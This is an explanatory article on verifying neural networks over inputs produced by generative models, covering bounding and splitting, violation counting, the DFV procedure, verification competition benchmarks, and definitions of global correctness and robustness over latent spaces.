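# Verifying neural networks on inputs drawn from a generative model

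## Neural network verification and the need for an input distribution

Neural network verification is the practice of proving mathematically how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a given set. Testing checks only a finite sample of inputs, whereas a verifier (the program that does the proving) covers infinitely many at once. Choosing the set is difficult for networks that read images. The simplest choice is every possible combination of pixel values, but almost all of these are noise that no camera will ever record. One remedy is to train a second network, a generator, that turns a short vector of random numbers into a realistic image. The generator's output becomes the input of the network under test, and the verifier checks the combined network over the generator's small input space. A statement such as "the network fails with probability at most one in a thousand" then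 refers to images that resemble real ones, and how far it also holds for real images depends on the generator.

### What a verifier proves

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple non-linear function to the results, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. On the input (1, 0), the hidden neurons' weighted sums are 5 and −1, ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and the last layer outputs −5.

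A property consists of a precondition, which specifies the inputs of interest, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy for all of them. For the toy network, the precondition might be that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition that the output is at least 0. The input (1, 0) satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition, so it is a counterexample. Verifiers usually negate the property and check whether any input satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. SAT means that such an input exists, and UNSAT means that none does. (Marzari and colleagues write the negation into the postcondition, so in their notation the postcondition holds for the *bad* outputs.) For image classifiers, the standard property is robustness, which requires the label to stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than some small ε from a given image.

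Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call a verifier sound if all its proofs and counterexamples are genuine, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but not useful. Still, soundness matters more in practice, and the scoring of the field's annual competition reflects this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one. They also note that many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, so a verdict very close to the boundary of a property can change with the details of execution.

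### Bounding and splitting

Most current verifiers combine two operations, and a network small enough to check by hand can illustrate both. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, let the hidden neurons be h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and let the output be y = h₁ − h₂. The property to verify is y ≥ 0.

The simplest way to bound y is interval arithmetic, which passes the end points of the input range through the network one operation at a time. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are valid but inconclusive, since the lower bound is negative. The lower bound is loose because it pairs the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which occur at opposite ends of the input range.

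So the verifier splits the range at 0.5 and tries again. On the left half, h₂ is 0 and y lies between 0 and 0.5. On the right half, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 and 1. Both lower bounds are 0, so the property holds on the whole range. With more inputs, the range becomes a box, and the verifier keeps a list of boxes. It discards those where the bounds prove the property, stops with a counterexample if the bounds prove a violation, and splits the rest. If the list becomes empty, the property is proved. This scheme is called branch and bound. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete, and Boetius and colleagues describe how splitting makes it complete.

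Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the practical choice between a complete search, whose running time is exponential in the worst case, and a relaxation that takes less computation but sometimes ends without an answer. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, uses linear functions as bounds instead of constants, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons that interval arithmetic loses. It can also split on whether a hidden ReLU is active as well as on the inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that it still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness tasks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The classifiers in those tasks had been trained for provable robustness, and each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of its range. A proof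 over *all* images is much harder. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for one with 784.

### From yes or no to a probability

A SAT answer provides one counterexample but doesn't show how many others exist. Marzari and colleagues therefore define the #DNN-verification problem, which also takes a network and a property but returns the number of inputs that meet the precondition and violate the property. Dividing this number by the number of all inputs that meet the precondition gives the violation rate. They round the inputs to a grid so that the counts are finite. For the toy network, with both inputs rounded to two decimals, the grid has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The output is negative at 8,951 of them, so the violation rate is 87.7%.

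As the grid gets finer, the ratio of counts becomes a ratio of volumes. Write B for the input box and V for the part of it where the network breaks the property. The uniform distribution on B has constant density 1/vol(B), so

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(B)}[x \in V] = \int_V \frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}\,dx = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(V)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}.$$

The share of the box that violates the property is therefore the probability of a violation when inputs are drawn uniformly from the box. Computing it is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the counting class #P, because for any logical formula one can build a ReLU network whose violating inputs match the formula's solutions one to one. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves the same hardness for counting the zeros of ReLU networks only three neurons wide. The exact counter that Marzari and colleagues tried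 took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and it did not finish within 24 hours on networks with five inputs.

Even an approximate count gives an engineer an estimate of how much of the input space violates a property, which a SAT result does not provide. ACAS Xu is an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose 45 networks take five numbers describing two aircraft and output turning advice. One of its standard properties concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and 34 of the 45 networks violate it. For one of those networks, Marzari and colleagues put the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence. They suggest interpreting such rates as estimates of the probability of an unsafe action. That interpretation assumes that encounters are spread evenly over all combinations of distance, angle and speed, which is not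 true of real encounters.

### Why the uniform distribution fails for images

The uniform distribution only crudely approximates real inputs when they consist of five physical quantities, and it is even worse for pixels. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. Drawing uniformly from all possible images of this size sets each pixel independently to a random brightness, and the result looks like television static.

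If an image's 784 pixels are drawn uniformly from the pixel box, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), their average brightness has expected value 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the probability that the average falls below 0.25 is at most exp(−2 × 784 × 0.25²) = e⁻⁹⁸, which is less than 10⁻⁴². Images this dark therefore fill less than 10⁻⁴² of the box, yet they include most images of a thin white digit on a black background. If someone altered a classifier so that it got all of these dark images wrong, its violation rate over the box would change by less than 10⁻⁴², which is too little to detect.

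*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) argues that a network learns to approximate a function that is meaningful only on the data distribution, the inputs that the network receives in use. These inputs make up a tiny share of the full input space, and the network's behaviour on the rest counts as undefined. For a digit classifier, an image of static has no correct label, so a "misclassification" of it is a false alarm, and engineers who try to diagnose and repair it are wasting their time.

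An UNSAT answer over the whole pixel box would be valuable, because the proof would cover every real image as well. But a single violating noise image rules out that answer, even if the network behaves correctly on every photograph it will ever be shown. The result is then a counterexample made of noise, or a violation rate that measures behaviour on noise.

### Other input distributions

One way to make the inputs plausible is to shrink the box. The robustness property does this by allowing only small changes to one real image. A uniform distribution over this smaller box treats every change within ε as equally likely and every larger change as impossible. The result therefore applies only to inputs close to that image, and not to other images or to the same object seen from another angle.

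Gaussian noise around one input has no hard boundary, and it makes small disturbances more likely than large ones. This suits sensor noise if that noise is Gaussian and, in the usual version, affects each pixel independently. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, take a broadly similar approach, treating disturbances as random variables and computing a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. Like the small box, the noise model does not specify which images occur in the first place.

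An analyst can write down the input distribution when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities. Boetius and colleagues use such a distribution over people to verify fairness. They check whether a network that makes hiring or credit decisions approves disadvantaged applicants at no less than, for example, 0.8 times the rate for advantaged ones. The proof applies only to the assumed population, so the same network might fail the check with a different mix of ages and incomes. This approach is impractical for images because nobody can write a formula for the distribution of views through a windscreen.

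The remaining option is to learn the distribution from examples. This assumes that the examples represent the inputs the network will receive in use and that the learned model reproduces the distribution of the examples. Toledo and colleagues add that, for verification, the model must generate inputs, not just flag unusual images, and must take a form that a verifier can analyze. A generator built as an ordinary neural network meets both requirements.

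### Three kinds of generator

These generators all draw a vector z from the latent prior, a simple fixed distribution such as a standard Gaussian, and use a trained function G to turn z into an image. The space of vectors z is the latent space. The generators differ in how G is trained.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which trains two networks together. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over the latent vectors that could have produced it. The decoder goes the other way, from z to a distribution p(x|z) over images. Training maximises

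$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

averaged over the training images. The first term rewards the decoder for reconstructing the image from its code. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it penalises codes that stray from the latent prior p(z). Without that penalty a random z might land in a region that the decoder never saw in training. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to x. To sample, one discards the encoder, draws z from the prior and runs the decoder. Strictly speaking the decoder's output gives the parameters of a distribution over images, which calls for a second random draw. Toledo and colleagues take the output itself as the image, so that G is an ordinary deterministic function.

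A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder and no reconstruction. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the generator against a discriminator D, a second network that receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data. The two play the game

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

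so the generator's only training signal is how well its images fool the current discriminator. With unlimited capacity and a perfect discriminator at each step, Goodfellow and colleagues prove, the generated images end up with exactly the distribution of the data. Real training has neither, and they warn of one failure in particular, in which the generator maps many different z to the same image and loses variety. Sampling takes a single pass through G. The model provides no formula for the probability density of a given image.

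A normalizing flow does provide one. Here G is an invertible network, built from steps whose effect on volume is easy to compute, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of any image exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z\big(G^{-1}(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial G^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where p_Z is the density of the latent prior. Training simply maximises this quantity over the training images, and sampling means drawing z and applying G. Invertibility has a cost, since z must have as many dimensions as the image. VAEs and GANs can be far more compact: in one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a GAN produces road scenes of up to 64 × 64 pixels from five numbers, one of which sets the distance to the vehicle ahead.

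The kinds of errors a generator makes matter as much for verification as the generator's size. Toledo and colleagues report the common view that GANs produce sharp images but miss part of the data, while VAEs cover more of the data but produce blurrier images, though newer VAEs have narrowed the gap. Blurry or malformed images can bring back the false alarms that the generator was meant to remove. Failing to generate some real images is more dangerous, because a proof over the generator's outputs does not cover them.

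## Joining the generator to the network under test

Feeding the generator's output to the network under test gives a single feed-forward network, the composed network f(G(z)), which a verifier can process like any other. This also turns questions about the probability of images into questions about the probability of latent vectors, which follow a known distribution.

### From images to latent vectors

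The generated distribution, written P_G, is the distribution of G(z) when z comes from the latent prior P_Z. The probability that P_G assigns to a set of images is the prior probability of all the latent vectors that G maps into that set. (Mathematicians call P_G the pushforward of P_Z under G.) Let V be the set of images on which f breaks the property. Then

$$\Pr_{x \sim P_G}[x \in V] = \Pr_{z \sim P_Z}[G(z) \in V] = P_Z\big(\{z : f(G(z)) \text{ violates the property}\}\big).$$

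The probability of a violation under the generated distribution equals the probability, under the latent prior, that the composed network fails. G doesn't have to be invertible, because the probabilities of latent vectors that map to the same image add up. The equation holds even if G produces nonsense, so drawing conclusions about real images also requires comparing the generated distribution with the data distribution.

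A generator with one latent number and two pixels is small enough to check by hand. Let z be a standard Gaussian and let G(z) = (ReLU(z), ReLU(−z)), so a positive z lights the left pixel and a negative z the right. Let the network under test compute f(x) = 2 − x₁ − x₂, and let the property be f(x) ≥ 0. The composed network is then f(G(z)) = 2 − |z|, which is negative when |z| > 2. The violation probability under the generated distribution is therefore about 4.6%. If the images were instead uniform over all pairs of brightnesses between 0 and 3, the violation probability would be 7/9, or about 78%. Almost all of those images have both pixels lit, and this generator never produces such images.

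Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, used the composed network to define when an image classifier is correct. Their definition has to deal with labels. Whether a classifier is right depends on what the image shows, and a random latent vector comes without a label. They therefore train a separate GAN G_c for each class c, and call a classifier f δ-correct if

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}[f(G_c(z)) = c] \geq 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every class } c.$$

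Eight digit classifiers all scored above 99% on the usual test images. Their accuracy, estimated by sampling, was between 97.8% and 99.6% on images from GANs trained on the standard digits, and between 92.8% and 97.7% on images from GANs whose training set included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Bad images may explain part of the shortfall, since five people who looked at 100 generated digits rejected or misread four of them. Still, changing the generator alone lowered each classifier's score by between 1.6 and 6.1 points. A violation probability therefore depends on both the network and the generator, and is incomplete unless the generator is named.

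### The DFV algorithm

Toledo and colleagues built a general procedure around the composed network, called distribution-based falsification and verification (DFV). DFV takes a network f, a property, a generator, a radius c and an existing verifier or falsifier. A falsifier searches for counterexamples but can't prove that there are none. Engineers train the generator beforehand, so they can improve or replace it without changing the rest of the procedure.

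DFV first places the generator in front of f as a stack of extra layers. Then it rewrites the property. The original property requires every image x that satisfies the precondition φ_X to give an output that satisfies the postcondition φ_Y. With d for the number of latent dimensions, the new property is

$$\forall z \in [-c, c]^d : \quad \varphi_X(G(z)) \Rightarrow \varphi_Y\big(f(G(z))\big).$$

The precondition still applies to the image, which is now an intermediate value inside the composed network. DFV therefore passes the generated image forward so that the tool can check the precondition on it alongside the output of f. If the property has no precondition, as in the experiments below, this step is unnecessary.

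Verifiers need a bounded input region, but a Gaussian is unbounded, so the latent input is restricted to the box [−c, c]^d. Toledo and colleagues would have preferred a ball of radius c around the origin, but the tools couldn't handle its quadratic constraint, so they used the smallest box that contains the ball. The share of the latent prior's probability inside the box depends on c and d. Other shapes with flat sides also work. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins a decoder to a driving controller in the same way and verifies the combined network over convex polytopes.

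Finally, DFV runs an existing tool on the composed network and the rewritten property. If the tool returns a violating latent vector, DFV feeds that vector to the generator, and the resulting image is a counterexample to the original property. Running f on the image confirms this, so the generator's faults affect only whether the image matters. A proof depends much more on the generator, because it covers only the images that G produces from the box.

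### Why the joined network is harder to bound

The composed network has few inputs, so splitting the input range takes little computation. But it is also deeper than f alone, and loose bounds can bring noise images back into the analysis. In the two-pixel example with z between −1.5 and 1.5, the minimum of 2 − |z| is 0.5, so the property holds. Interval arithmetic first bounds the generator's output, with each pixel between 0 and 1.5. It then gives the final output a lower bound of 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, which is inconclusive. That bound corresponds to an image with both pixels lit, the kind the generator was meant to exclude.

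Splitting the latent range at 0 solves the problem in this example. For positive z the right pixel is always 0, so the output is at least 0.5, and the same holds for negative z with the pixels swapped. An image generator has hundreds of pixels whose values vary together, and interval arithmetic encloses its outputs in a box of pixel values where most of the images are again static. The verifier has to split the latent region until these boxes are small, or use bounds that include how each pixel depends on z. The linear bounds of α,β-CROWN preserve some of this dependence.

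### What each kind of generator offers a verifier

VAEs, GANs and normalizing flows can all take the place of G, but they differ in ways that matter for a proof.

| | VAE decoder | GAN generator | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent dimension | free choice, often small | free choice, often small | equal to the number of pixels |
| Finding z for a given image | approximate, from the encoder | no encoder, needs a search | exact, by inverting G |
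| Density of a given image | a lower bound, for the model with output noise | none | exact |
| Support in image space | thin without output noise, full with Gaussian noise | thin | full |
| Functions to bound | often ReLU, with a sigmoid at the end | often ReLU variants, with a sigmoid or tanh at the end | often exponentials and products |

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of points it can produce. If G turns two latent numbers into a 784-pixel image, its support is a curved two-dimensional sheet in a 784-dimensional space. The sheet has no volume, so the generated distribution has no density over images, and a real photograph will practically never lie on it. A normalizing flow avoids this, but it needs as many latent inputs as pixels, which is 784 even for a small digit, so splitting its latent space into smaller regions is as hopeless as splitting the pixel space.

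The encoder of a VAE is useful when a proof should cover a particular photograph and its variations. It maps the photograph to a latent vector whose decoded image resembles it, and the verifier can then check a small region around that vector. With a GAN, the user has to search for such a vector, and the search may return one whose image doesn't match the photograph.

Activation functions used to be a severe restriction. Of the three verifiers that Toledo and colleagues tried, only VeriNet handled anything other than ReLU, whereas decoders usually end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that keeps brightness between 0 and 1. They replaced it with a version built from ReLUs:

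$$\mathrm{Sigmoid}(x) \approx \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - 0.25x)\big).$$

This approximation of the sigmoid is a straight line from 0 at x = −2 to 1 at x = 2, and flat outside that range. It differs from the true sigmoid by up to about 0.12, so a proof applies to the decoder with the approximation rather than the one with the true sigmoid. Current tools need this workaround less often. For example, α,β-CROWN can bound sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions, pooling and whole transformers, according to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

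Taking a VAE decoder's output as the image, without the second random draw, can change the violation probability. If the decoder describes a Gaussian with mean G(z) and standard deviation σ in each pixel, a full draw from the model is G(z) + σε, where ε contains one standard Gaussian number per pixel. The full model's violation probability is the probability that f fails on G(z) + σε, while the composed network gives the probability that f fails on G(z). Either can be larger, since noise can make f fail on an image it handled correctly or succeed on one it mishandled. A proof that includes the noise would have to treat ε as an input, which for a 28 × 28 image adds 784 dimensions to the latent space. Leaving out the noise keeps the problem small, but training fits the noisy distribution to the data, so a good training score is no direct evidence that the means alone have the right distribution.

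### Counterexamples and proofs on clothing images

To find out whether DFV leads to better counterexamples, Toledo and colleagues trained VAEs on FashionMNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 grey images of clothing. They tested a small classifier against 20 properties. None of the properties needs a label for the image, so there was no need for a separate generative model for each class, like the GANs Fijalkow and Gupta used. Ten of the properties apply only to images that the network assigns to a particular class, and compare that class's score with the scores of two others. For example, if the network classifies an image as a sneaker, its sneaker score must be closer to its sandal score than to its shirt score. The other ten are similar but apply to every image, whatever the predicted class.

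They tested the classifier alone and with a decoder in front, running four falsifiers and three verifiers five times on each property in both conditions. That gave 100 runs per tool and condition, each limited to one hour. The decoder had a 2-dimensional latent space and 24 hidden neurons, small enough for every tool to load, and the latent box had radius 3.

They measured the quality of a counterexample by passing it through a second, larger VAE 100 times and comparing each reconstruction with the original. The comparison uses structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The median similarity was below 0.1 for counterexamples from the bare classifier and above 0.6 for those found with the decoder. Without the decoder, the falsifiers found what looks like random noise, and the verifiers found blocks of similar pixels with no recognisable content. With the decoder, most counterexamples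 look somewhat like boots, trousers or sandals.

The score calls for some caution because a VAE computes it. A large VAE trained on clothing will easily reconstruct the smooth images that a small VAE trained on the same clothing produces. The results hint at this, since the counterexamples found with the decoder tended to score higher than the median *real* test image. They can't be more realistic than real images, so the score must partly measure likeness to VAE output. The difference between 0.1 and 0.6 is too large, and too visible in the pictures, to be due to this effect alone, but smaller differences between generators are much harder to interpret.

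The number of counterexamples also fell. PGD, an attack that follows the network's gradient towards a violation, succeeded in 85 runs on the bare classifier and 71 with the decoder. Toledo and colleagues expected a decline because the decoder removes irrelevant inputs. But the counts in their appendix suggest that two of the verifiers found fewer counterexamples because they mostly ran out of time on the composed network, and a timeout doesn't show that a violation has disappeared. Neurify went from 59 counterexamples to 7 while its timeouts rose from 40 to 93, and VeriNet went from 49 to 2 while its timeouts rose from 51 to 98.

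The most interesting result for verification is the main text's claim that nnenum, the third verifier, "was able to prove 25 problems" with the decoder attached. There were only 20 properties, so this must count runs, perhaps five properties each proved in all five runs. But the appendix lists 25 nnenum runs as "unknown" and no runs as proved for any tool, so one of the two must be wrong. If the appendix is right, the study contains no proofs. If the main text is right, nnenum proved properties over a learned set of images that nobody had proved for the whole pixel space, though the set was a two-dimensional surface from a very small decoder.

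In a further experiment, Toledo and colleagues trained 90 VAEs with different latent dimensions, depths and widths and ran PGD on all of them, using the same classifier and the same 20 properties. When the VAEs were grouped by latent dimension, the number of counterexamples per group ranged from 866 to 1,306 out of a possible 1,500. More latent dimensions tended to give more counterexamples, with little further gain beyond eight. Deeper decoders gave fewer counterexamples, but these had higher similarity scores. Among the VAEs with eight latent dimensions, the median score was 0.58 with one hidden layer, 0.68 with two and 0.79 with four. For one of these VAEs, increasing the radius of the latent box from 0.25 to 1.25 raised the number of successful PGD runs from 25 to 95 out of 100.

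### A drone controller

The same study includes DroNet, a network of about 475,000 neurons that reads a 200 × 200 greyscale image from a drone's camera and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. Its ten properties forbid sharp turns when the predicted probability of collision is low. For instance, if the probability is 0.1 or less, the steering angle must stay within 5° of straight ahead. The permitted angle grows with the probability.

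Toledo and colleagues built one VAE and one GAN for these images, each with 512 latent dimensions. The verifiers could not handle networks of this size, so the team used only PGD. On the bare network, PGD found a violation of each of the ten properties in all five runs. With the VAE in front, it found 28 violations across six properties, and with the GAN, nine across two. Counterexamples from the bare network scored at most 0.11 in similarity, and those from either generator scored at least 0.42. The VAE's counterexamples were blurry road scenes, while the GAN's had sharper lines but fewer recognisable parts of a road.

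The experiment shows that at least six of the ten properties fail on images that look roughly like roads, so the violations on the bare network were not all artefacts of pixel noise. It does not show that DroNet satisfies eight of the properties on realistic images, because a falsifier can miss violations that exist. Gradient search may work less well through a GAN than through a VAE, and the two generators also cover different images.

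### How large a network current tools can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2021, and the annual verification competition includes three benchmarks with a generator inside the network. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, several tools solved all of them completely:

| Benchmark | Composed network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Tools that solved every task |
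|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | road-scene generator + discriminator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Distribution shift | image-distorting generator + digit classifier | 342,000 to 855,000 | 792 | 65 | 7 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | runway-image generator + taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 6 |

The cGAN (conditional GAN) benchmark uses the road-scene generator that takes the distance to the vehicle ahead as an input. The discriminator has a second output that estimates this distance from the generated image, and the property requires the estimate to stay close to the requested value. When it doesn't, there is no way to tell from the composed network whether the generator placed the vehicle at the wrong distance or the discriminator estimated the distance incorrectly from a correct image. The same ambiguity arises whenever the correct answer comes from the generator's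 input instead of the image.

In the distribution-shift benchmark, the generator receives a digit and a code for a distortion, in this case a shear, and outputs the distorted digit. Of the 792 inputs, 784 are the pixels of the original digit, which stay fixed within each task, so the verifier has to handle only about eight varying inputs. Each proof covers a range of distortions of one image, and each new image requires another proof.

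The results for a composed network of 68 million parameters and a decoder with 24 hidden neurons aren't directly comparable. Kaulen and colleagues describe the cGAN tasks as confining the distance and the latent variables to small ranges, whereas DFV attempts to verify a box that extends three standard deviations in every direction. The number of inputs that vary, and how far they vary, probably limit a proof at least as much as the parameter count does. DroNet has only about 320,000 parameters, yet the verifiers of 2021 couldn't handle it behind a generator with 512 latent dimensions. Ladner and colleagues kept all three benchmarks for 2026, with 21 tasks on eight networks for the cGAN, so the competition still tests verifiers on small latent regions.

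### Diffusion models and repeated steps

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which produce an image gradually. Sampling starts from pure noise with as many numbers as the output, and a trained denoising network removes a little of the noise at each step. Flow matching is a related method, in which a trained network v gives a direction of movement and the sampler follows it in small steps of length h:

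$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h \cdot v(x_k, t_k).$$

In both methods, G is a single network applied repeatedly, and the composed network contains one copy of it for each step.

Generating an image in fifty steps takes fifty times as much computation as generating it in one. A verifier's computation can grow much faster, because the bounds computed for one step are the input range of the next, and any looseness compounds. If every step made the range 1.5 times wider than necessary, the final range would be 7.6 times too wide after five steps and more than 600 million times too wide after fifty. Splitting can counteract this, but the starting noise already has as many dimensions as the image. Many diffusion samplers also add fresh noise at every step, which gives the composed network another set of random inputs as large as the image. With fifty steps and 784 pixels, it would have about 40,000 inputs.

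*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) attempts to verify diffusion models despite this. The models generate planned trajectories, which are much smaller than images, and the method searches for boxes in latent space where every generated trajectory satisfies given constraints. To keep verification feasible, the researchers trained the diffusion models on shorter trajectories than their GANs, used few denoising steps, and chose a deterministic sampler, which leaves the starting noise as the only source of randomness. Verification still took considerably longer than for the GANs. Suitable boxes were also harder to find, because the search kept returning to the same latent regions. The researchers attributed this to the restrictions they had placed on the model, so the measures that made verification feasible also seem to have made the generator worse.

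Training a one-step generator to imitate a diffusion model would remove the repetition. The violation probability would then apply to the one-step generator's images, and any difference between the two generators would also need to be checked.

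## Statements that can be proved over the latent space

A proof about the composed network f(G(z)) can cover every latent vector in a region, or only most vectors drawn from the latent prior. It can also show that a whole neighbourhood of each vector is safe, or compare two generated images. These choices affect how much computation the proof needs and how badly a faulty generator distorts the result.

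### Every latent vector, or most of them

DFV aims at region safety, which covers every vector in a latent region R:

$$\forall z \in R: \quad f(G(z)) \text{ satisfies the property}.$$

No probability appears in this formula. A single violating vector makes it false, however unlikely that vector is.

In Fijalkow and Gupta's definition of global correctness, a classifier is δ-correct if, for each class c, it misclassifies at most a share δ of the images that the generator G_c produces. Because the limit applies to each class separately, good results on one digit can't make up for bad results on another. A classifier that misclassifies only 10% of the generated 8s has an average error of 1% over the ten digits, but it is only 0.1-correct.

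Region safety implies global correctness if the region contains at least 1 − δ of the latent prior's probability. The reverse doesn't hold, because a bound on the probability of failure doesn't show where the failures are. Showing that a particular group of images is safe therefore requires a proof over a region that contains it.

### Safe neighbourhoods

Global correctness checks one point at a time. Fijalkow and Gupta's stronger definition, global robustness, draws a random latent vector and then requires the classifier to be right on everything near it:

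$$\Pr_{z}\big[\forall z' : \|z - z'\| \leq \varepsilon \Rightarrow f(G_c(z')) = c\big] \geq 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every class } c.$$

The two-pixel example from the previous section can satisfy global correctness but fail global robustness. Its output f(G(z)) = 2 − |z| is at least 0 with probability 95.4%, which is enough for δ = 0.05. With ε = 0.5, however, the whole neighbourhood of z is safe only if |z| ≤ 1.5, which has probability 86.6%.

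The difference can be much larger. Suppose z is again a single Gaussian number and a network fails only when z lies within 0.00005 of a multiple of 0.1. It fails on about 0.1% of random draws. But every z lies within 0.05 of a multiple of 0.1, so with ε = 0.05 every neighbourhood contains a failure, and the probability in global robustness drops from 99.9% to zero.

There is also a minimum difference, which no network can avoid. If a network fails with probability p under a standard Gaussian prior, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

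$$\Pr_z[\text{some failure lies within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } z] \geq \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \varepsilon\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian number and distance is Euclidean. This holds in any number of dimensions. A failure probability of 1% means that at least 9% of latent vectors have a failure within distance 1, and at least 37% have one within distance 2. In a 64-dimensional latent space these are short steps, since a typical latent vector has length 8.

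Global robustness is also slow to check, because each random z requires its own region-safety proof over a small ball. Fijalkow and Gupta say one such proof takes between dozens of seconds and a few minutes on a medium-sized network, and a decent estimate needs tens of thousands of them. At one minute each, 10,000 proofs take about a week. They therefore didn't estimate the global robustness of any classifier, and instead searched for pairs of latent vectors within ε of each other whose images the classifier labels differently. They found such pairs in less than a minute. These pairs show that some neighbourhoods are unsafe, but not how many.

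### Latent distance and image distance

The ε in global robustness is a distance between latent vectors. Moving z by 0.1 in one direction might change the shape of a digit, while moving it by 0.1 in another might change almost nothing. Fijalkow and Gupta assume that nearby latent vectors "often" give similar images, and they support this with a random walk in latent space, along which the generated digits change gradually. Even where nearby vectors do give similar images, a latent distance does not convert into a number of pixels at a fixed rate, and an ε of 0.1 in one generator is not comparable with an ε of 0.1 in another.

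Two generators can even produce the same distribution of images and give a classifier different global robustness. For example, a generator G with two latent dimensions can be turned into a new one that first rotates z around the origin by an angle proportional to the length of z, and then applies G. A standard Gaussian has the same density in every direction, so the rotated vectors have the same distribution as z, and every set of images keeps its probability. Global correctness therefore cannot change. But the rotation may move two neighbouring vectors of slightly different length far apart before G is applied, so the neighbourhoods contain different images. Global robustness therefore depends on how training happened to arrange the images in latent space, as well as on which images the generator produces.

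### Where the correct label comes from

In both of Fijalkow and Gupta's definitions, every image from G₈, the generator for the digit 8, counts as an 8. This label is correct as long as G₈ produces only 8s.

Suppose G₈ turns 4% of latent vectors into images that people would read as a 3, and a classifier labels every image as people would. It scores 96% on class 8, although it has made no mistakes. A worse classifier that labels all of these images 8 would score 100%. More generally, if a share β of the images from G₈ show some other digit, the classifier's true error rate on all images from G₈ can differ from the measured violation probability by up to β.

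A classifier fails region safety if it correctly labels even one 3 that G₈ generates inside the region. In global robustness, a 3 also causes failures at nearby latent vectors. If 4% of latent vectors give a 3, then by the isoperimetric inequality at least 23% are within distance 1 of a vector that gives a 3, and an accurate classifier fails on the neighbourhood of every vector in that 23%.

Fijalkow and Gupta allow for bad images through δ, and suggest requiring 96% accuracy from a classifier because their human readers identified that share of the generated digits. This makes the target realistic, but it can't distinguish a classifier that misreads 4% of good images from one that correctly rejects 4% of bad ones. Their search for counterexamples makes bad images even more likely. It starts from a random image produced by G₈ and takes up to 16 small latent steps, each chosen to raise the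 classifier's score for 3. An obvious way to raise that score is to find a latent vector for which G₈ produces something like a 3, so someone has to look at each counterexample before blaming the classifier.

### Pairs of nearby images

Comparing two images removes the need for a label. A function is k-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs is never more than k times the distance between the inputs. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, consider this too strict a demand on networks over all possible inputs, since ordinary training does nothing to enforce it. They require it only for most pairs of nearby inputs from a generator:

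$$\Pr_{x, x' \sim P_G}\big[\,\|f(x) - f(x')\| \leq k\,\|x - x'\| \;\big|\; \|x - x'\| \leq r\,\big] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

Probabilistic Lipschitzness develops an idea from *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). The PROLIP algorithm for this property works on boxes in latent space. It bounds both the prior probability of a box and the Lipschitz constant of f on the images produced from that box.

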